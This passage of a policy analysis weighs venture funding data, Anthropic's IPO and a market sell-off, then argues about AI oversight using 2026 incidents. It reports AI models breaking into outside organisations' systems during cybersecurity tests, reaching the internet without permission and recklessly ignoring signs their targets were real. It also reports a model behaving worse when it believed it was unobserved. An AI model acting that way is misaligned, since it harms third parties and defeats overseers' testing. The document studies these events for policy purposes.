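| Denver | 75 | $0.6 billion | 2% | 0.4% |

Anthropic's $65 billion round accounts for about two thirds of the Bay Area's deal value. Without it, the area's share of US deal value would have been 43%. A researcher who used deal value to measure the effect of SB 53 would therefore mostly be measuring fundraising by Anthropic, the company Sacks accuses of causing the damage.

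Deal count avoids this problem, but Denver has too few deals to detect a small effect. If investors make deals more or less independently, an average of 75 per quarter will vary by chance by about nine (the square root of 75), or 12%, in either direction. A 5% drop would be lost in that variation. Colorado's original AI law also never took effect, so only the effect of anticipating it could be measured.

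There is no sign that capital is leaving California. Bay Area companies have raised $492 billion since the start of 2025, about two thirds of the US total. However, PitchBook and NVCA note that the big startup centres' share of deal count has fallen from recent highs. Three of the four centres in their grouping are in California or New York, so a critic could link the decline to the laws, but high rents or remote work could explain it just as well.

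### Interest rates, exits and cheaper software

Several things unrelated to state law changed at the same time, and some were large enough to outweigh its effect. The first was interest rates, which were below 1% in 2021. In mid-2026, Chambless expected the Federal Reserve to keep its main rate between 3.5% and 3.75% for the rest of the year. The hypothetical startup deal failed if the investor's required return rose by more than 2.3 percentage points, so an investor who raised it by as much as interest rates had risen since 2021 would have rejected the deal, whatever legislators did.

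Investors have also struggled to get their money back. Only 18 venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 private companies were each worth $1 billion or more on paper. Venture funds recently paid their investors 11.7% to 12.8% of fund assets in a year, compared with a long-run average of 18.7%, according to The National Law Review's *The Venture Market Is Not Recovering. It Is Reorganizing* (2026). Investors who have not been paid are slow to commit more, and those who do prefer famous firms. Only 81 first-time funds finished raising money in the first nine months of 2026. Dina reports that on one trading platform, shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 sell for 59% less than their price in that round, which suggests that many startups were heavily overvalued in 2021, a year often used as a benchmark.

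PitchBook and NVCA point out that coding tools have made software cheaper to build and that founders can start from an existing model, which helps explain the increase in new companies. Cheaper software may also mean that some founders need less outside money, so a fall in deals could be a healthy sign. But progress in AI also attracts enormous sums to the few companies that train the models, and investors who buy into those rounds have less money for other companies.

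PitchBook and NVCA attribute market conditions mainly to AI and scarce exits. But in the policy notes, NVCA's president mentions a "growing regulatory patchwork" and calls temporary preemption central for startups. NVCA lobbies for investors, so it would have had reason to highlight lost deals if its data contained them.

These figures don't rule out a modest loss. If state laws had prevented 5% of US deals in 2025, there would have been about 17,200 deals without those laws instead of 16,348. That difference is smaller than the fall in 2022 or 2023, and the totals would not reveal it. The data also omit companies that were never founded, and they do not separate companion chatbots, where the new duties are heaviest, from the rest of AI. Narrower categories exist, but they overlap. In CB Insights' figures for the second quarter, developers of language models, coding agents and legal agents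 together raised $210 billion, almost the entire world total, so the same giant rounds must appear in more than one category.

### The argument that danger attracts money

Warnings could also affect investment without leading to any law. Some people in Silicon Valley say Amodei exaggerates the risks of AI to boost Anthropic's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He answered that some of his concerns can already be verified and that the company is judging the others as best it can.

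The accusation is based on the idea that warning about a model's dangers also advertises its power. A model that could take over computer networks could presumably also do a lot of useful work. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for catastrophic risks, told CBS that the abilities a model would need to help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that could help make vaccines. An investor who believes the warning therefore has a reason to buy. Amodei himself makes a milder commercial argument. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. In that argument, safety is a selling point, and the danger only explains why customers should care about it.

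But a warning may also frighten customers, encourage lawsuits and persuade legislators to act. In the investor's formula, it may raise both the payoff from a success (X) and the chance that a law ends the business (q). If a warning convinces an investor that the payoff will be 25% larger, a 20% chance of a fatal law cancels the gain, because 1.25 × 0.80 = 1. Which effect is larger will differ between companies. The developer that issues the warning may get most of the benefit of looking powerful, while a small startup in the same industry faces the regulatory risk without the publicity.

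### Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic's share sale

Safe Superintelligence, whose name refers to the danger of advanced AI, was founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two others. It raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Kommersant reports. Fear of AI evidently does not keep investors away from such a company. But Sutskever is among the best-known researchers in the field, and investors might have backed his company whatever its name. Databricks, which sells data management software, raised the same amount that quarter without warning that its product could cause a catastrophe.

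Anthropic had to describe the danger of AI in a legal document when it applied to sell shares to the public, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its admission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. SpaceX, which had merged with Musk's xAI, devoted 38 pages of its filing to risks, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

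The filing is poor evidence that Anthropic uses danger as an advertisement, because companies must disclose risks to investors and may be sued if they omit one that later materialises. Its statements about Anthropic's own interests are more informative. The company told investors that a serious safety incident, even one caused by another company's model, could provoke a public backlash or stricter regulation and hurt its business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that the company listed uncertainty about AI laws among its risks. A company that expected to profit from every new rule would have less reason to write that, although lawyers tend to include such passages routinely.

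Investors bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) despite the warnings and bills. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO ever. A private share sale on the same terms brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The price rose 17% on the first day of trading, although the market was weak. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq index was down more than 11% since early October. Amodei had spent the autumn asking the industry to slow down, and at the opening ceremony he promised to take as long as safety required.

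Two months of public alarm did not stop Anthropic from raising a record sum, but that does not mean the alarm helped. SpaceX set the previous record in June, raising $75 billion with far less talk of catastrophe. Anthropic's growth could by itself explain the demand for its shares. Its revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October, up $10 billion from a month earlier, and the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year had grown from about 1,500 to 11,900 in nine months. That growth is also evidence against the idea that warnings frighten buyers, at least buyers of Anthropic's own products.

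A good first day of trading is also weak evidence that a stock will do well in the longer run. Of the ten largest earlier US technology IPOs that PitchBook and NVCA examined, only three had gained value after a year.

OpenAI had also been on course to sell shares in 2026, but Altman postponed the very large sale, citing safety, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may also have had financial reasons for waiting. The difference between the two companies may be that OpenAI had to explain a recent accident, while Anthropic was mostly warning about future ones, though Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

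### The sell-off of 14 September

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September 2026, and stock markets reopened on Monday. In early New York trading, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 1.7% and an index of chip companies fell 6%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2% in Asia.

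Economists use event studies to estimate how much of such a fall is due to the news. They compare each share's return with what its past behaviour would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's average drift, which is close to zero for a single day, and b is how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If chip shares normally move 1.5 times as much as the Nasdaq 100, they would be expected to fall about 2.6% when the index falls 1.7%. The remaining 3.4 points of their fall would be abnormal. The method probably understates the effect here, because the warning pushed down the market as well as chip shares.

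Investors do not seem to have read the warning as an advertisement, but they did not sell off all technology stocks either. International Business Times Australia's *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* reports that shares in the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday rose. Investors probably expected slower AI progress, which would reduce chip sales and delay the replacement of conventional software by AI agents. They were reacting more to a proposal to slow down than to the danger itself, and some startups would gain from a slowdown for the same reason Adobe would.

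It is also hard to tell which news moved prices. Over the same weekend, Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, and Altman ruled out a share sale that year. Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) mentions two older worries, the industry's growing debts and the highest bond yields in years. Technology shares fell again after the November elections, when investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry, but voters' anger about data centres was also a factor.

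One bad Monday and one successful share sale are each a single observation. A better test would cover dozens of warnings over several years and compare developers that issued them with developers that did not, excluding days with other important news. For startups, there is not even one observation. The third quarter ended 18 days after Amodei's essay, and investors usually negotiate a round for weeks, so almost every deal in the latest funding data was under way before he wrote it.

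## The argument that oversight depends on warnings

Clark, Amodei and other defenders of safety warnings argue that governments cannot oversee AI companies unless the people who build the models speak up. Their argument has four steps.

1. Developers are the first to see a model behave dangerously.
2. Outsiders cannot see it, because they have neither the unreleased models nor the records of what the models did.
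3. Legislators act only on problems they know about.
4. If developers stay silent, legislators will therefore learn of a danger by chance or from a disaster.

The argument that silence does harm could hold even if Sacks is right that warnings sometimes produce bad laws, but its defenders would then have to show that silence does more harm than the warnings do.

### Clark's and Amodei's versions

In his Berkeley speech, Clark described a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find a real creature, and some of them want to turn the light off again. One of his examples came from Anthropic's tests, in which the company's newest model sometimes acted as if it knew it was a tool. The public knows about that result because the company chose to publish it.

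Besides asking for more warnings, Clark told his audience of AI specialists to spend less time persuading people of particular dangers, such as AI-designed weapons, and more time listening to what worries them. He said people who fear for their jobs should force AI companies to share economic data, and people who fear for children's mental health should force the companies to monitor for harm and report it.

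He also expected that "there will surely be some crisis", and said that a crisis lets politicians take more ambitious measures. He wanted disclosure rules in place before then, probably because legislators who write a law in the weeks after an accident, without good records, have to guess at what caused the accident. They might then ban too much, or the wrong thing.

In March 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why a company would tell the public that its product might cause mass unemployment or end the human race. Thompson pointed out that Ford and General Motors did not talk about road deaths in the 1910s and 1920s. Clark replied that technology companies had lost the public's trust by promising only benefits, and that it would be negligent not to say how AI could go wrong (Thompson, 2026, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*). The car comparison also shows a limit of the argument that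 oversight depends on warnings, because anyone could see a car crash and legislators did not need Ford to tell them about it. Warnings from developers matter most when the danger is inside the company and outsiders cannot see it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei relies less on public pressure and more on routine publication. He wants developers to monitor their models and publish the problems they find, so that users know what to watch for and other developers can check their own models. Some companies will not do this voluntarily, and he thinks the worst of them could endanger everyone, so he wants laws to require it. He would start with transparency laws such as SB 53 and add stricter rules only if stronger evidence of danger appears. He accepts that AI may progress more slowly than he expects and that badly designed safety rules can waste time without making anyone safer.

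His essay also raises a problem with the first step, which is that some models can detect when they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model so that it believed nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. A developer may therefore miss dangerous behaviour in its own model.

### Who knew about the break-ins of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered the systems of real outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Readers can use the dates to check the first two steps of the argument.

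| Company | When it happened | When the company understood it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Meta | unclear | by late July, according to the testing firm | 5 August |
| Google | May | late July | 18 September |

Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models broke into, detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) confirmed five days later that its models were responsible, having made the connection only the day before. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, when it saw models reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand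 how much those signs mattered.

Outsiders then had to wait for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July. The company published its full technical report on 26 August.

Anthropic began to search its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. The review missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

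An exclusive in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and a company statement made Meta's incident public. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, like Anthropic's. NPR's Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Two days after the statement appeared, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask when Meta had detected the activity, whether it had told any federal agency, and whether its models had done anything similar before.

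Google waited longest to tell the public after learning of its incident. Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, told Google in late July that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Google informed those companies and federal authorities, but it disclosed the incident publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026). Google said the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised the mistake.

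No law appears to have required any of these public announcements. California's frontier safety law had been in force since January, but the state said that OpenAI's break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Even reportable incidents are reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

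### What the dates do to the argument

The first step of the argument is too simple, because developers were the first to hold the records but did not always read them. Anthropic did not see its models' behaviour until months after it happened, and Google heard about its own model from a contractor. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks AI companies should pace themselves without outside oversight. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes his advice to run as fast as possible and pause if the company seems out of control, but a company cannot follow that advice if it has not noticed the behaviour that should make it pause.

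The second step holds up better, with exceptions. The organisations that Anthropic reached did not know that a model had been in their systems. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Outsiders can therefore observe dangerous behaviour if they are its victims or if a developer gives them access to the model.

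The third step of the argument is the weakest. California passed SB 53 before any of these incidents, mainly because of forecasts, and states passed chatbot laws after families went to court. Legislators have several ways to learn about harm from products on sale, but far fewer ways to learn what an unreleased model does inside a company.

The sequence of events supports Amodei's point that one company's disclosure helps the others. Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and Irregular alerted Google only after that announcement. Without it, the incidents at Anthropic and Google might still be unknown. But these were reports of past incidents, so they are only indirect evidence that speeches about what AI might do in future are valuable.

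### Evidence before regulation

Critics of AI safety laws have long objected that a forecast is not evidence. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that rules on AI risk should be "rooted in science and fact". Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz wanted legislators to wait until researchers understood what risks AI adds beyond those of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to base an estimate on.

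*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all of these people and replies to them. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a poor reason to delay a labelling rule, since the label provides the missing information.

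The paper lists 15 process rules for AI, such as incident reports, risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully adopted one, the creation of a government institute that studies AI. California's SB 53 has since imposed several of the others on the largest developers working in the state.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms also give no sign before they occur. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers discount safety warnings. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more proof.

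The tobacco comparison does not fit AI well, because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI developers warn that theirs might be. It better fits companies and investors who oppose regulation, but not everyone who asks for evidence is trying to protect an industry. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, make a serious point about probability.

The paper is also too quick to call the drawbacks of process rules negligible. It quotes legal advice that discourages employees from writing down dangers, because the documents could lose the company a lawsuit. A company that must report whatever it finds may likewise decide to look less carefully. Casper and colleagues would counter this by making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare one developer's records with another's. That might work for a risk assessment that every company has to write, but would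 work less well for an incident that nobody looked for.

Critics also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues agree that this could happen, but say it would be because the information those rules produced had persuaded legislators, which they consider a proper use of evidence.

The 2026 incidents showed that a model can break into a stranger's computers without anyone telling it to, which a critic could reasonably have called hypothetical in 2024. But the incidents killed nobody, so they do not refute what Lofgren and her colleagues wrote about mass casualties, and they provide little evidence about biological weapons.

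*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in bad policy and those who wait may leave people unprotected. The report presents SB 53 as a way out, because the law gathers evidence while the larger questions remain open. The report's contributors know the subject well but have close ties to the people the law affects. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that receives incident reports, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

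### Alarms that come too often

Sacks called Anthropic's warnings "fear-mongering", and Amodei partly agrees with that criticism when it is applied to other people's warnings. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the "least sensible voices" in the debate attracted the most attention. He says these people used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a partisan issue. He wants people to discuss the risks soberly, but his colleague's speech about a creature in the dark does not clearly meet that standard.

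Exaggeration can give listeners much less reason to pay attention to warnings, including those about real dangers. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous, and a developer warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A listener who hears a warning should then raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to 32%. If the developer still warns about 90% of the dangerous models but also about 60% of the safe ones, the listener should raise the estimate only to 7%.

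It is difficult to tell which of the real warnings were exaggerated, because a catastrophe that has not happened yet may still happen. Warnings with dates are easier to judge. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away, a period that ends in August 2027. If nothing happens by then, he can point out that he wrote "might", but a forecaster who repeatedly predicts harm too early should lose some credibility.

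Confirmed incidents do not persuade everyone either. In September, after three of the four companies had disclosed break-ins, President Trump rejected limits on AI development and said he was more worried about losing the lead over China, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). He may have believed the reports and still thought keeping that lead mattered more.

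### What companies leave out

A company that decides for itself what to disclose can also decide how serious to make it sound. In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, after further tests, it withdrew that interpretation and concluded that its models had ignored evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements.

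Anthropic deserves credit for the correction. But for six weeks, the only detailed account of its models' behaviour made them look better than they were, and nobody outside the company had the records to challenge it.

Voluntary disclosure also puts companies that search thoroughly at a disadvantage. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for an outside evaluator, and announced it the day after Coxon resigned. A rival that never searched would have had nothing to announce. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose might therefore favour the careless ones. Defenders of the argument from silence can accept this, because it is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

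The last common objection is that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from harms that already exist. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on the public, but the design of oversight shows some sign of it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers have planned independent verification mainly around frontier models and catastrophic risk, when the need for a check depends more on how people use a model. For example, the same model might draft emails and screen job applicants, and only the screening may call for an outside evaluation. Some of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so broader requirements could bring them business. Their point about job applicants is still good, and Clark's own list of what the public should demand includes employment and child safety.

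### Turning a warning into something others can check

A warning such as "our models might escape our control" is hard to confirm or refute. Reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside evaluators are all ways to get more specific claims, such as "on this date this model entered that company's system," which investigators can check against records.

Reporting duties link oversight to warnings most directly. Under SB 53, the state can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to report an incident or makes materially false statements about its compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

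The 2026 incidents exposed two gaps in the law. It covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, and its 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. Even if the law had covered Anthropic's January break-in, the 15 days would not have started until August.

The amendment that OpenAI proposed in August would narrow both gaps. A duty to monitor models would make it harder for a company to benefit from not checking them. But the proposal, as Engadget quotes it, covers only conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Google says its model stopped before doing any damage, so the company could argue that the model had compromised nothing confidential.

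Company disclosures can also be hard to compare. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for them. Two companies can therefore test for the same danger in different ways, and a reader of their reports may be unable to tell which model is safer.

Whistleblower protection helps when a company knows about a danger and hides it. SB 53 lets covered employees sue a developer that punishes them for reporting catastrophic risks. However, late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The Illinois law protects only staff who work on risk, so it might also exclude an engineer who trains models, as Coxon did.

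Better whistleblower protection would probably not have exposed the 2026 break-ins sooner. At Anthropic, nobody seems to have known about them. At OpenAI, a team had seen the early signs, but the right people did not understand them, and there is no indication that anyone was afraid to speak.

Outside evaluators can examine what a company has missed or played down. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models and published their own report on the same day as the company's. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers records from before and after the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic would have to agree to extend it.

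That last condition illustrates the main weakness. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public gets to read. Evaluators have also complained of very short deadlines and limited access to models. Even a good evaluation goes out of date, because its findings apply only to the version of the model tested.

Hiring an outside tester does not guarantee that tests will be safe or that the public will hear about failures. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all reached the internet through test environments that Irregular, an outside testing firm, had worked on. When Irregular found out about break-ins involving Google's models, it told Google. Both companies had known for about seven weeks when the public learned of them from a newspaper.
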